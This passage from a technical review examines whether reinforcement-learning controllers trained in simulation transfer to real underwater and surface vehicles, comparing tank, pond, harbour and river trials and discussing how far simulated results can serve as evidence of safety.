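Simulation can also supply examples for a policy that imitates people. For *AQUAACT*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) recorded pilots driving a BlueROV2 Heavy for 2.0 hours at Blue Grotto, a freshwater spring in Florida, and a simulated copy for 17.9 hours. Each recording pairs the camera images with the pilot's joystick commands, so a model can learn to predict the pilot's command from the images.

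To make the simulated recordings useful, the team ran the vehicle's own flight-control software inside the simulator and adjusted the simulated water forces to match measurements. The simulated vehicle's steady speed was typically within 8% of the real one's for joystick movements between a quarter and three quarters of the full range.

They then tested whether the simulated recordings reduce the need for real ones. The task was to scan a sunken platform by moving sideways along it while keeping it in view. They used two vision-language-action models, which turn an image and a written instruction into commands. They trained one version of each model on simulated scans and then real ones, and the other on real scans alone.

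| Training of the smaller model, SmolVLA | Correlation with the pilot's sideways commands | Right direction, left or right |
|---|---|---|
| One real scan (3.7 minutes) | −0.05 | About half the time |
| Simulated scans, then one real scan | 0.73 | 88% |
| All 13 real scans (28 minutes) | 0.70 | 88% |

A correlation of 1 means the model's commands rise and fall exactly with the pilot's, and 0 means no relation. By these measures, the simulated scans replaced about 24 minutes of real driving. The model with one real scan still had a larger average error (0.124) than the one with all 13 (0.100). The benefit shrank as the number of real scans grew. With four or more, SmolVLA's error no longer differed significantly between the two versions, and for the larger model, π0.5, the difference disappeared at seven.

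Neither model drove the real vehicle. Wu and colleagues scored them on how well they predicted the pilot's commands in four recorded scans from another day. This is an easier test than driving, because after a small mistake, the next image in the recording still comes from the pilot's correct position. When a model drives, its mistakes move the vehicle and can build up.

The models did drive in the simulator, but they performed poorly. Wu and colleagues gave each of seven models 50 attempts across six kinds of task. The best, π0.5, fully completed ten attempts, only two of them without a collision. Another model completed nine, six of them without a collision. Of all 350 attempts, 72% included at least one collision. No model completed the pipeline task in a combined 70 attempts. The models used standard training settings, not adapted to underwater work, so better results are probably possible.

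### Aligning two vehicles in a harbour

The first sea trials addressed optical communication between vehicles. Light can carry megabits or even gigabits per second under water, while sound carries only kilobits, but a light beam is narrow and reaches less than 100 metres. One vehicle therefore has to stay near the other and keep its lamp pointed at it. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Underwater Wireless Optical Communication Alignment Policy between AUVs*, Weng, Matsuda and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to do this and ran it on Tri-TON, a 230 kg hovering AUV. An autonomous surface vehicle, BUTTORI, took the place of the second AUV.

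The policy chose only a forward speed, up to 0.2 m/s, and a turning rate, which conventional software converted into thruster commands. In simulation, the team added random errors, typically 0.1 m/s in the forward and sideways speeds, to both the measured and the actual motion, so the simulator did not need an exact model of the vehicle.

Tri-TON worked without outside cameras, satellite positioning or radio. Every six seconds, it exchanged sound signals with BUTTORI to measure distance and direction. It could move 1.2 metres between measurements at its top commanded speed, so it used its DVL and gyroscope to estimate its position in the meantime.

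In a tank eight metres long, wide and deep, Tri-TON reached the right position in about 50 seconds and held it for more than 250 seconds. The team then moved to Hiratsuka Port in Japan and described one run there in detail. Tri-TON came within 0.34 metres of the ideal position after 17 seconds and then stayed about a metre away. Its heading was less well controlled, with the largest deviation at 97 seconds. Weng and colleagues attributed this to the vehicle's inertia and the delay in its thrusters, which their simulator had left out. At 123 seconds they began moving BUTTORI, and Tri-TON fell behind but followed. After they stopped driving BUTTORI, the distance shrank to 0.20 metres.

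A second version, described in *Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Link Alignment Control in Unknown Environments Using Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, Chun and colleagues, 2024), addressed the delay by adding the last five measured speeds to the policy's inputs, so that the policy could compare its commands with what the vehicle had done. Training also penalised commands that differed sharply from recent speeds. In simulation, removing this penalty raised the average distance error from 0.65 to 1.10 metres. In another trial at Hiratsuka, Tri-TON kept its distance error within one metre and its angular error within 10 degrees. Whether 10 degrees is accurate enough depends on the beam's width, and Weng and colleagues suggest combining the method with a lamp that can adjust its own aim.

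Their comparison with line-of-sight guidance took place in simulation, over 1,000 attempts each. Line-of-sight guidance is a conventional method with a simple rule: the vehicle heads for the target and slows down as it gets closer.

| Average in simulation | Policy | Line-of-sight guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Longest unbroken alignment | 92 seconds | 98 seconds |
| Error in distance | 0.65 m | 0.58 m |
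| Error in angle | 3.55 degrees | 3.86 degrees |
| Sum of forward speed commands | 41 | 96 |

The simple rule held the link slightly longer and was slightly closer to the right position, but the policy commanded less than half as much forward movement, which could save energy on a long mission.

In another sea trial, Tri-TON tracked a platform on the seabed. According to *Machine Learning for Underwater Optical Wireless Communication Systems* (2026), the vehicle established alignment in 18 seconds and stayed within 1.10 metres of the target distance. Its bearing and elevation errors stayed within about 10.5 and 1.7 degrees, respectively. The survey describes transfers like these to real AUVs as rare. Roche and colleagues have since taken a simulation-trained policy to a reef.

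### Tracking a moving target by sound

Ivan Masmitjà and colleagues used a policy to decide where a vehicle should go to locate something under water. They collaborated with MBARI, a marine research institute in California, and published the resulting paper in *Science Robotics* in 2023, according to the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya's press release *Reinforcement learning helps underwater robots to locate and track objects*.

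The vehicle measures only its distance from the target, using sound. One measurement puts the target somewhere on a circle around the vehicle. Further measurements narrow down the position, but if the vehicle travels in a straight line, a target 300 metres to its left gives the same distances as one 300 metres to its right. The vehicle has to turn to tell them apart, and keep choosing useful positions as the target moves.

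Masmitjà's team trained the policy to choose the route, while a separate program estimated the target's position from the distances. The training software, published as *Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Underwater Target Tracking*, builds on a simple environment in which vehicles are moving points. This is enough for learning to choose a route because the vehicle's existing autopilot handles waves, drag and thrust, but it could not teach a vehicle to control its thrusters. In *Reinforcement Learning Allows Underwater Robots To Locate And Track Objects Underwater*, team member Narcís Palomeras explains that the simulation included the real vehicles' control architecture, which made the software easier to install before the sea trials.

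According to CORDIS's *New algorithms enable the use of adaptive autonomous underwater vehicles*, many existing AUVs had processors too weak to run the standard machine-learning packages, so the team rewrote the trained network in basic mathematical operations. A rewritten network needs its own checks, since an error in the rewrite would change the policy even though the training stayed the same.

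The field tests, in Monterey Bay and elsewhere, lasted more than 15 hours in total. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, describes an AUV that carried the policy. The team's own project report on CORDIS more specifically describes a Wave Glider locating an underwater docking station and a long-range AUV in Monterey Bay. A Wave Glider travels on the surface, where it can use satellite positioning and its crew can reach it by radio. The trial is good evidence that a policy can choose routes at sea for hours, but weaker evidence about a submerged vehicle that must also estimate its own position.

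### What the trials have in common

| Trial | Vehicle and water | Source of position | Real-water evidence | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaffre and colleagues | BlueROV2 Heavy, indoor tank | Outside camera and marker | 10 runs per condition | Fixed-gain PID, in the tank | Error 2.35 times smaller in still water, 3.72 times smaller in a current |
| Chaarani and colleagues | Girona AUV, tank | Marker on the dock | 10 attempts | No conventional controller | 8 dockings |
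| Yao and colleagues | 16 kg robot, pond | Marker at the centre of the orbit | 35 runs | PID, in simulation | 29 completed |
| Wu and colleagues | BlueROV2 Heavy, freshwater spring | Not used by the models | 4 recorded scans, no driving | Same models without simulated training | Simulated data replaced about 24 minutes of real driving |
| Weng and colleagues, 2022 | Tri-TON, tank and harbour | Sound signals exchanged with the target | One harbour run described in detail | Earlier hand-written method, in simulation | Usually about 1 m from the ideal position |
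| Weng and colleagues, 2024 | Tri-TON, harbour | Sound signals exchanged with the target | Several runs | Line-of-sight guidance, in simulation | Within 1 m and 10 degrees |
| Masmitjà and colleagues | Wave Glider, Monterey Bay | On the surface | More than 15 hours at sea, all tests | Other learning algorithms, in simulation | Located a docking station and a moving AUV |

The most important limit of these tests is that the vehicles had outside help with positioning. Those in tanks and ponds could see a printed marker, as CUREE did for Cai and colleagues, or had a camera watching them. Tri-TON's target answered its sound signals and reported its own position, which a pipeline or a wreck would not do.

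The runs were also short. If the successful dockings are typical, the ten attempts by Chaarani and colleagues lasted less than ten minutes in total. Chaffre and colleagues ran their learned controller for about 140 minutes in total. By contrast, Autosub3's longest mission would take more than three days at one metre per second. A draining battery, a drifting sensor, a slow leak or a change of tide has little chance to affect a run of a few minutes.

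The sea trials lasted longer or took place in rougher conditions, but their policies had easier tasks. Tri-TON's policy chose a speed and a turning rate, and Masmitjà's chose a route. Yao and colleagues' policy, which commanded thrusters directly, ran in a pond. Conventional software below the policy compensates for many of the simulator's errors, so success at sea with a speed command is little evidence of how a policy that commands thrusters would perform there. It does suggest a cautious way to introduce learned control, starting with decisions that a conventional controller can carry out and, if necessary, reject.

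Most comparisons with conventional methods took place in simulation, which favours the policy because it trained on similar equations. The learned controller's advantage also depends on how much work went into the conventional one. It was large against a controller whose gains nobody had tuned in the tank, and small against the PID controller to which Yao and colleagues had added a recovery rule. For Tri-TON, line-of-sight guidance did slightly better than the policy on distance. A fair test would give both controllers the same sensors, recovery behaviour and hours of tuning in the water.

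Published trials probably also overstate how often transfer works. A team whose policy fails in the tank has more reason to change it and try again than to publish the failure. Fosso and colleagues tested several vehicle configurations in a pool and Tunçay and colleagues tested in a tank, but nobody has counted how many policies failed before a team published one that worked.

Success rates also don't show whether a robot hit its surroundings. Yao and colleagues mention that the robot hit the edges of the pond more often on the ellipse than on the other paths. Only one ellipse run failed, near the floor, so the seven successful runs probably include some in which the robot hit the edge.

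## What decides whether a policy transfers?

Engineers disagree about how to make a policy trained in a simulator work in the water. Some say the simulator has to be accurate, because a policy can only learn to handle forces present in its training. Others accept a rough simulator and vary it so widely that the real vehicle's behavior falls within the range of variations. A more recent suggestion is to restrict the policy's commands so that the vehicle never moves in ways the simulator gets wrong.

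The three approaches have different drawbacks and lead to different predictions. Making the simulator accurate takes flow calculations or days in a pool. Varying the training conditions widely takes only computing time but can make the controller cautious, and restricting the policy gives up some of the vehicle's agility. If accuracy decides whether a policy transfers, a policy from a poor simulator should fail in water however much its training varied. If variation is enough, a rough model should do about as well as a careful one. If restrictions are what matter, a crude simulator should be good enough for a policy that stays within the movements the simulator describes well. Several experiments from 2026 bear on these predictions.

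### Three drag models for one vehicle

Roche and colleagues trained policies for the same six-thruster AUV with three drag models: the box model, a model fitted to their coasting runs, and a flow-based model that uses the neural networks trained on CFD.

The fitted model was the only one based on measurements of the real vehicle, but it was the least accurate overall because most of those measurements came from low speeds. Its average force error against CFD was 27.2 N, larger than even the box model's 18.5 N. The flow-based model was the most accurate, but its networks were trained on the same kind of CFD data, so the trials in water matter more than this comparison.

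In a tank, the vehicle traced three sides of a 1.7-metre square. A corner counted only if the vehicle came within 20 cm of it and within 25 degrees of the right orientation. The team repeated the test with three sets of reward weights, from a conservative set to an aggressive one that encouraged more thrust. The flow-based policies reached the most corners overall, and their results varied least between the sets. The box policies were very sensitive to the weights, and the fitted ones were mediocre with all three sets. Sensitivity to the weights matters because engineers choose them largely by trial and error, and each wrong choice wastes time in the tank.

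The next trials took place in Lameshur Bay in the US Virgin Islands, in fairly calm water. Each policy followed a larger pattern with three four-metre sides five times, giving 15 segments. Compared with the box model, the flow-based model reduced the median tracking error by 19%, the median time by 11% and the median control effort (the sum of squared motor commands over time) by 31%. The vehicle only had to come within half a metre of each corner and could have any heading there, so the policies trained on cruder drag models also completed the pattern. The better drag model made the vehicle more accurate and efficient but was not essential for completing the pattern.

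It became essential when the team bolted 0.907 kg, about 3.5% of the vehicle's weight, to the stern. They had trained three new policies for this test, one per drag model. They varied volume and balance in training by enough, according to their calculation, to cover the extra weight. In simulation, the box policy lost almost half its reward under the wider variation, a warning that it might fail on the real vehicle. The fitted and flow-based policies kept nearly all of theirs, so the simulator predicted that both would work.

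In the tank, the flow-based policy reached all 15 waypoints, though more slowly and with more thrust than before. The fitted and box policies reached none. The simulator's predictions had been right for two policies and badly wrong for the third. Errors like this also weaken simulation as evidence of safety.

Roche and colleagues conclude that randomisation may not make up for important errors in the underlying model. They suspect that the decisive difference was coupling, where drag along one axis depends on motion along another. The flow-based model includes much of this coupling, which the other two leave out. But the flow-based model was also more accurate at higher speeds, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages. The experiment also tested only one trained policy per model. Five trials show that the policy trained with the fitted model fails reliably, but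 not that a policy from a second training run with that model would fail too.

### Three kinds of simulated water in one pool

Zhang and colleagues also studied this question in pool trials. Their simulator, FinsSim, offers a calibrated version of Fossen's equation, a surface-mesh model, and a simplified equation without added mass. The table shows each model's error in the replay test and the results of the policies trained in it.

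| Water model | Replay error | Position error and setpoints held, no randomisation | Position error and setpoints held, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.315 | 0.08 m, 7 of 8 | 0.09 m, 7 of 8 |
| Surface mesh | 1.104 | 0.75 m, 0 of 8 | 0.20 m, 0 of 8 |
| Simplified | 1.374 | 0.60 m, 0 of 8 | 0.61 m, 0 of 8 |

The model that worked had a lower replay error than those that did not, and the difference is larger than the measurement uncertainty. The calibrated model's error is probably between 0.26 and 0.34, and the mesh model's between 0.92 and 1.28. A replay test takes little pool time and needs no trained policy, so it is an easy early check.

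Randomisation cut the mesh policy's position error by almost three quarters, but the policy still scored zero because success required staying within 10 cm of the target on every axis for ten seconds. The same result might have counted as a successful transfer for a robot that only had to stay within half a metre.

Most of the simplified policy's error was vertical, with the vehicle settling about half a metre too high or too low. A wrong estimate of buoyancy or vertical thrust can cause a steady offset like this, but a drag error cannot, because a vehicle at rest in still water has no drag. The calibration included a constant force on each axis, and getting the vertical force right may have mattered as much as getting all the damping coefficients right.

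Simulating the water accurately was not enough when the position estimate was poor. When the team added random errors to the calibrated policy's position input, it held two setpoints instead of seven, and its average position error rose from 8 cm to 66 cm. The added errors were typically only 5 cm, and errors of that size are easy to produce by accident. The team's overhead camera was typically off by 5.7 cm before they corrected for light bending at the water's surface, and by 0.7 cm afterward.

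A more detailed simulator may not always produce a better policy. When the team removed the thrusters' gradual response from the simulator, the new policy held six setpoints instead of seven, but its average position and heading errors were smaller. They call the benefit of modelling the response inconclusive.

Zhang and colleagues justify using a single random seed, 42, by saying that they were studying transfer, not the policies themselves. They ran other seeds but left those results out for lack of space. Reporting only one seed is a weakness, because a difference of one setpoint could easily come from the seed. The gap between seven setpoints and none is more convincing, especially as both uncalibrated models failed with and without randomisation.

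Weak reporting of this kind is common. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey covering many kinds of robot, graded one claim about transfer from each of 185 papers. Only 15 papers had both a comparison that isolated the cause and a measure of how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication of any of the claims.

### Accurate numbers or accurate motion?

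A simulator with carefully measured parameters can still move the vehicle wrongly because it leaves out other effects. *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* therefore fitted its simulator in two stages. It first calculated the drag and thruster values of a small twin-propeller boat from open-water runs. It then replayed the recorded thruster commands in 256 parallel simulations and adjusted nine values, each by up to 30%, until the simulated tracks matched the real ones.

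One policy was trained for each of four setups. Each policy was then tested on a river in calm weather, with three path-following runs and four station-keeping runs.

| Simulator used for training | Path-following error | Station-keeping error |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated values only | 0.42 m | 1.07 m |
| Values adjusted to match four recorded manoeuvres | 0.42 m | 0.39 m |
| Adjusted values, with wider randomisation | 0.55 m | 0.64 m |
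| Values adjusted to match one zigzag manoeuvre | 2.91 m | 0.57 m |

Matching the recorded tracks cut the station-keeping error by 64% but made no difference to path following. This is probably because the boat follows a path mostly by driving forwards, and the adjustment changed its main forward drag coefficient by only 2%. The adjustment changed its resistance to sideways drift and its turning behaviour by about 30%, and both matter more when the boat has to hold its place in a current.

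Five of the nine values ended at the edge of the permitted 30% range. They probably compensate for some other error in the simulator rather than describe the boat itself, and the best match may lie outside the range. Such a fit can work well for manoeuvres like the recorded ones but fail for others.

The zigzag policy, for example, earned about as much reward in training as the others, so nothing in the simulator suggested a problem. On the river, it missed a turn and became unstable. One manoeuvre had not provided enough information to determine all nine values, and the policy relied on some that were wrong.

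### How far can wide randomisation go?

The strongest underwater evidence for randomising widely comes from Yao and colleagues, who trained a marker-circling robot's policy on another vehicle's hydrodynamics, varied by up to 50%. The robot still completed 29 of 35 runs in a pond.

Their simulator did model the thrusters' lag, dead zone and thrust curve, and the noise and delay of the camera measurements. But the team never tested a policy trained without the variation in hydrodynamics, so nobody knows how much that variation contributed to the success. A policy trained without the variation in starting positions completed 16 of 20 simulated trials instead of all 20, as did one trained without the penalties on jerky motion.

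Elsewhere, wider variation had mixed results. On the river, it led to worse performance on both tasks than the adjusted simulator with modest variation. That test gave the widest ranges to the values that the fitting had changed most, so sideways drag varied by 30% and the loss of thrust at speed by less than 3%. These ranges may have little to do with how uncertain each value is. In simulated tests by Cai and colleagues, the widest range also did worse than a narrower one, but randomisation helped Zhang and colleagues' robot to follow a moving target.

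Randomisation works best on errors that a range of parameter values can represent, such as an uncertain payload. It does not help with forces missing from the equations, such as the turning moment on a vehicle that drifts sideways.

Work on other robots led He and Xu to a similar view. They describe a 2018 study in which randomisation alone did not get a four-legged robot walking. The robot's developers first had to improve their motor model, and then randomised only the remaining uncertainty. *Sim2Sea* (2026) describes a policy that steered a full-sized ship in open water after training with what its developers call targeted randomisation.

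### Keeping the policy within known limits

*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* makes the opposite case to Roche and colleagues. It studies a soft robotic fish whose single motor pulls tendons to bend the tail from side to side. In the paper's deliberately simple simulator, the force of the water depends only on how fast each part of the fish is moving at that instant. The simulator leaves out the swirling wake behind the tail, which gives a real fish much of its thrust.

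This creates a loophole. The speed v of a tail that swings with amplitude A at frequency f is

v = A · 2πf

and the simulated thrust grows with the square of v. A wide swing of 30 degrees once a second therefore gives the same simulated thrust as a flutter of 5 degrees six times a second. Real water may treat them very differently. When the team let a policy command the motor directly, it chose the flutter, in a range of movement where nobody had checked the simulator against the real fish.

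The team solved this by having the policy set only the frequency, amplitude and centre of a smooth, repeating tail movement. A separate program generates the movement and caps its frequency. The team chose the cap to match the runs used to fit the fluid model, in which 92% of the tail's motion, measured by the spectral power of its speed, was below four strokes a second. In simulation, 97% of the motion was in that range with the restricted policy and 44% with the unrestricted one.

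The fish then swam in an outdoor pool without further training, while an overhead camera tracked it and its target. It came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 fixed targets and within 20 cm of 13. In runs that people disturbed, for example by prodding the fish with a stick, it came within 20 cm of seven of the eight targets. The team placed the targets by hand, so these counts are not a general success rate.

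This is a striking result for a simulator without a wake, but it doesn't prove that the restriction was responsible. The team never ran the unrestricted policy on the fish. They also mistakenly set the frequency cap to six strokes a second at deployment, instead of the four used in training. Only 62% of the real tail's motion was in the measured range, or 77% after correcting for that mistake, so the fish worked partly outside the limits that are supposed to explain its success.

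The "low-fidelity" equations still took considerable work. The team measured the tail's stiffness under 42 test conditions and fitted 15 fluid coefficients to recorded swimming. In an earlier version, where they had not fixed the weight distribution at the values in the design drawings, the simulated fish swam backwards.

The restriction made the fish less agile. The fish failed to reach any of four targets between 90 and 120 degrees to its side because it could not turn tightly enough in a pool 5.5 metres long. It followed a figure-eight cleanly in one of ten attempts.

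Some AUV policies in earlier trials, such as Tri-TON's and that of Chaffre and colleagues, were similarly restricted and left the thrusters to conventional software.

### A hidden limit in the motor controller

A policy may fail to transfer because of an error unrelated to water. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* tested a 36 kg surface vessel that drove to points where floating waste might be. The team sent the vessel to the same 15 targets under each of 14 conditions, once in simulation and once on real water, for 210 matched pairs of trials. A trial succeeded if the vessel passed within 15 cm of the target on its first approach.

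Early tests had shown a mismatch between the thrust the policy commanded and the thrust the vessel produced. The cause was a proprietary microcontroller that limited how quickly commands could change. The team found this limit by measuring the electrical signal sent to the motors while varying the command. They then added the limit to the simulator, and also trained one policy without it for comparison.

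| Condition in the field | Targets reached | Control effort per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15 of 15 | 33 |
| Position estimate 0.1 seconds late | 15 of 15 | 33 |
| Policy trained without the rate limit | 11 of 15 | 64 |
| No rate limit in training, and late position estimate | 9 of 15 | 64 |
| Right thruster at half strength | 14 of 15 | 53 |
| 5.2 kg payload, 20 cm off centre | 15 of 15 | 42 |
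| Large errors in the target's position in the camera image | 15 of 15 | 34 |

The policy trained without the limit swung the vessel from side to side. It had learned to control motors that reversed at once, so it kept correcting too late and too strongly. The delay in the position estimate was harmless by itself but made this policy worse. Testing in a second simulator would have only partly revealed the problem, since the same policy reached 14 of 15 targets there.

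The team concludes that, for this task, a simulator should prioritise modelling the motors accurately, then the water, but that this order should not be generalised to other tasks. They trained policies with five random seeds, found similar results in simulation, and tested one of the policies on the water. This is better practice than publishing a single seed, but it does not show whether all five would have transferred equally well.

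### Do the results conflict?

The conclusions contradict each other if taken as general rules, but differences between the tasks explain most of the disagreement. Drag was decisive for the AUV with a payload and apparently unimportant for the marker-circling robot. A wrong motor model spoiled the surface vessel's runs, but the fish swam well even though its developers later found that the motor model used in training was very unlike the real motor.

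| Vehicle | Task | What mattered most in the tests | What mattered less |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUV of Roche and colleagues | Reach exact positions with extra weight | The drag model | Simulated reward |
| Pool robot of Zhang and colleagues | Stay within 10 cm of a point | Calibrated dynamics, a good position estimate | Thruster lag |
| Boat in *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* | Hold position in a river | A simulator that reproduces recorded motion | Wide randomisation |
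| Pond robot of Yao and colleagues | Circle a marker slowly | Handling a lost marker, smooth commands | Exact drag, probably |
| Waste-collecting vessel | Drive through a point | The motor controller's rate limit | Camera noise, payload |

Speed explains part of the difference. In the pond, Yao and colleagues' robot took about a minute to complete an orbit. If the radius was 0.75 metres, as in the simulated tests, the robot moved at about 0.08 m/s. For a vehicle whose drag is 75 N at 1 m/s and rises with the square of speed, drag at 0.08 m/s is about 0.5 N. A 50% error in the drag model is then about 0.25 N, which any feedback controller can correct for. Roche and colleagues trained their policies to cover up to five metres in ten seconds, an average of up to 0.5 m/s. At 0.5 m/s, the same vehicle's drag is about 19 N, and a 50% error is more than 9 N.

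How a policy's commands reach the motors explains more. On the waste-collecting vessel, the policy commanded the thrusters directly, and a hidden limit kept the thrust from matching the commands. In the pool, Zhang and colleagues' policy requested forces, and a separate control loop measured each motor's speed and corrected it. The real motors therefore did roughly what the simulator assumed, whether or not it modelled their lag. The fish's smooth, slow strokes gave its sluggish motor time to follow. Restricting a policy can thus make an inaccurate motor model tolerable.

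Whether a policy counts as transferring also depends on how much error the experiment allows. A policy that is 20 cm off target fails in one experiment and would pass in another. Cai and colleagues used the same box model of drag that later failed with the payload, but their policy held position above a marker well enough to count as a successful transfer.

In each of these cases, a policy failed when it relied on something that the simulator got wrong by more than the task could tolerate. A more accurate simulator leaves the policy fewer errors to rely on, randomisation makes it less likely to rely on any exact value, and restrictions keep it away from movements that nobody has checked. Most of the successful teams combined these approaches. Even the fish's developers varied the fluid coefficients by 20% in training.

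How much each factor contributes is still an open question, because none of these studies compared all three on one vehicle. A direct test would train policies with and without a calibrated model, with and without wide randomisation, and with direct or restricted commands. Using five random seeds for each of the eight combinations gives 40 policies, which would take a few hours to train in the fastest simulators but several weeks to test in a tank.

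A policy with access to recent measurements can also work out during the mission how the vehicle is responding and adjust to it, an option the dispute tends to leave out. He and Xu describe walking robots that adapt like this within a fraction of a second. Weng and colleagues took a small step in this direction with the underwater vehicle Tri-TON by giving its policy the vehicle's last five measured speeds. Adapting could help most with errors that change during a mission, such as those caused by a draining battery, but adaptive policies are also harder to test because their behaviour depends on recent measurements.

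### Conditions a reader can check

The experiments suggest four checks to make before a simulation-trained policy goes into the water. Nobody has tested them as a set. Failing one is a good reason to expect poor transfer, though passing all four does not guarantee success.

**The team measured the vehicle's dynamics at the speeds the policy uses.** Engineers can compare the speeds and turning rates that the policy reaches in simulation with those in the measurement runs. If the policy travels at 0.6 m/s and the runs stopped at 0.4 m/s, the drag model is a guess between those speeds. The comparison should include combined movements, such as turning while drifting sideways, because single-axis runs provide little information about them. Engineers should also replay some recorded runs that they did not use to fit the model. For the fish, the corresponding quantity was tail-beat frequency. For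 a propeller-driven vehicle, it is also useful to compare how often the commands reverse, because a simulator that models motors poorly tends to reward rapid reversals.

**The simulator includes everything between the command and the thrust.** That covers the dead zone, the delay, the thrust curve in both directions and any limits in the electronics. The reliable way to measure these is to send step commands through the vehicle's own software and record the thrust, along with the signal reaching the motor if the thrust doesn't match the command. If the policy requests forces from a lower-level controller, the team should test that the controller still delivers them when several thrusters are near their limits.

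**Transfer depends partly on whether the sensors at sea resemble those in training.** If a policy has worked only with a camera above the pool, the team can prepare it for a Doppler velocity log (DVL) and a compass by giving it position errors of the size and kind those sensors produce, including slow drift, delays and missing readings.

**The payload is within the range of training.** The surface vessel's 5.2 kg payload, mounted 20 cm off centre, moved its centre of mass by about 2.5 cm, and training had covered shifts of up to 5 cm. Under water, buoyancy matters as well as weight. During training, Roche and colleagues varied their vehicle's volume by 2%, which changes its buoyancy by the weight of about 0.52 kg of water. If their 0.907 kg payload was solid steel, it weighed about 0.79 kg in water and was outside that range, unless the vehicle was slightly buoyant to begin with. The flow-based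 policy still worked. A crew that adds a new sensor housing should weigh it in water, calculate how far it shifts the vehicle's balance, and retrain and retest if either figure is outside the training range.

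## How far can simulation results count as evidence of safety?

A simulator can produce thousands of results overnight, so a team may want to use it to estimate the risk of harm as well as performance. Whether this works depends on what the team measures and whether it can show that the simulated results match the vehicle's behavior in water.

### Tracking error, task success and safety

Tracking error is an average, so it can stay low even when a vehicle collides with something. Suppose a vehicle hovers one metre from a steel pile for ten minutes, staying 5 cm from its setpoint except for two seconds when it lurches a metre and hits the pile. Its average error is only 5.3 cm.

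A robot can also become less safe after transfer without its success rate falling. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that a robot arm may place objects as accurately as before but exceed its force limits, or still avoid collisions but lose the margin it needs to recover from a mistake.

A safety measure counts the harm itself, or breaches of a limit meant to prevent it.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
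|---|---|
| Collisions | Contacts per run, with the speed or force of each |
| Distance to structures, people and the seabed | The smallest value in the whole run, not the average |
| Depth breaches | How often, how far and for how long the vehicle leaves its permitted depths |
| Response to faults | The share of faults after which the vehicle surfaces or reaches another safe place |
| Loss of the vehicle | Missions from which the crew does not recover it |

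Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, reduce a whole run to one number that is negative if the run was unsafe. For the vehicle at the pile, with a minimum distance of half a metre, the number could be

h = (smallest distance to the pile during the run) − 0.5 m

A run that comes within 0.4 metres scores −0.1. Because h also measures how close each safe run came to the limit, a team can notice a developing danger before anything breaks.

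A simulator can miss collisions if it checks for contact only at intervals. A vehicle moving at 1 m/s travels 20 cm between checks made five times a second, so it can clip a corner undetected. The ship simulator in *Sim2Sea* avoids this by checking the whole path the hull sweeps between steps.

Few underwater trials measure a safety outcome directly. *Cross-platform Learning-based Fault Tolerant Surfacing Controller for Underwater Robots* does, by testing whether a robot called U-CAT could reach the surface. U-CAT surfaced in 24 of 28 real trials with the learned controller and in 8 of 14 with the baseline controller. If the two controllers were equally reliable, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the result favours the learned controller but is not conclusive.

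### What a few real trials can show

The policy that Chaarani and colleagues trained docked in eight of ten attempts, an observed success rate of 80%, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its true rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval, the usual range of rates compatible with a result, runs from about 44% to 97%. A policy with a true rate of 44% would succeed eight or more times in about one in 40 such tests, and a policy with a true rate of just over 97% would succeed eight times or fewer equally rarely. For the 29 orbits in 35 that Yao and colleagues' robot completed, the interval runs from about 66% to 93%.

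Showing that failures are rare takes many more trials. If a vehicle fails with probability p in each trial, the probability of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, a team needs a run of successes that a vehicle with a 1% failure rate would achieve less than 5% of the time:

0.99ᴺ < 0.05, which gives N = 299

If one trial fails, the team needs 473.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with them, at 95% confidence |
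|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A team could run 299 short dockings in a tank in a few weeks, but the same standard is far harder to meet for the loss of a vehicle on a mission. Autosub6000 made 68 missions between 2007 and 2012, and at that pace 299 missions would take more than 20 years. The Gothenburg team lost Ran after more than 40 successful missions under ice. Forty missions without a loss are compatible with a risk of up to 7% on the next one.

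The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that their conditions resemble those of use, and that the vehicle and policy stay the same. Repeating a docking 299 times from nearly the same position in still water is closer to one independent trial than to 299, and it provides no evidence about docking in a current. If the policy is retrained, the count starts again from zero.

### Why more simulated runs do not solve the problem

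A simulator can run 299 dockings in minutes, or a million in a day or so. But those runs estimate the success rate in the simulator. The expected squared error of a simulated estimate has two parts:

(simulated rate − real rate)² + (variance of one simulated run) / (number of runs)

Suppose a docking policy succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts and 75% of real ones. A million simulated runs will determine the 90% to within a tenth of a percentage point, but it will still overstate the real success rate by 15 points, because more runs reduce only the sampling error.

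A simulator's accuracy can vary from policy to policy. In the payload test by Roche and colleagues, the simulator's predictions were accurate for two policies and badly wrong for a third. Such errors tend to be optimistic, because a policy can learn to exploit the simulator's flaws.

A mathematical guarantee about a simulator may not hold under conditions the simulator leaves out. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) test a controller that an earlier method had designed to avoid obstacles. That method assumed that the same command in the same situation always has the same effect. When they ran the controller 1,000 times from one starting point in Gazebo, a simulator where sensors and motors behave slightly randomly, the small wheeled robot crashed 44 times. A team that ran it only ten times would have had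 a 64% chance of seeing no crash.

Their own method compares a simple mathematical model with the detailed simulator at many points, works out how much the two can differ in each situation, and designs a controller that tolerates that much difference. The resulting guarantee holds in the detailed simulator. It extends to the real robot only if that simulator is close to reality, which their experiments do not test because they are all simulated.

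### Combining real and simulated trials

Simulated runs become more useful when a team pairs some of them with real trials. The team runs n trials in the water and simulates each one with the same starting position, payload and current. It then simulates k more trials without running them in the water. Comparing the pairs shows how far the simulator can be trusted, and the extra runs show whether the n real trials happened to be easy or hard.

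Statisticians call this the method of control variates. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, apply it to robots with the estimator

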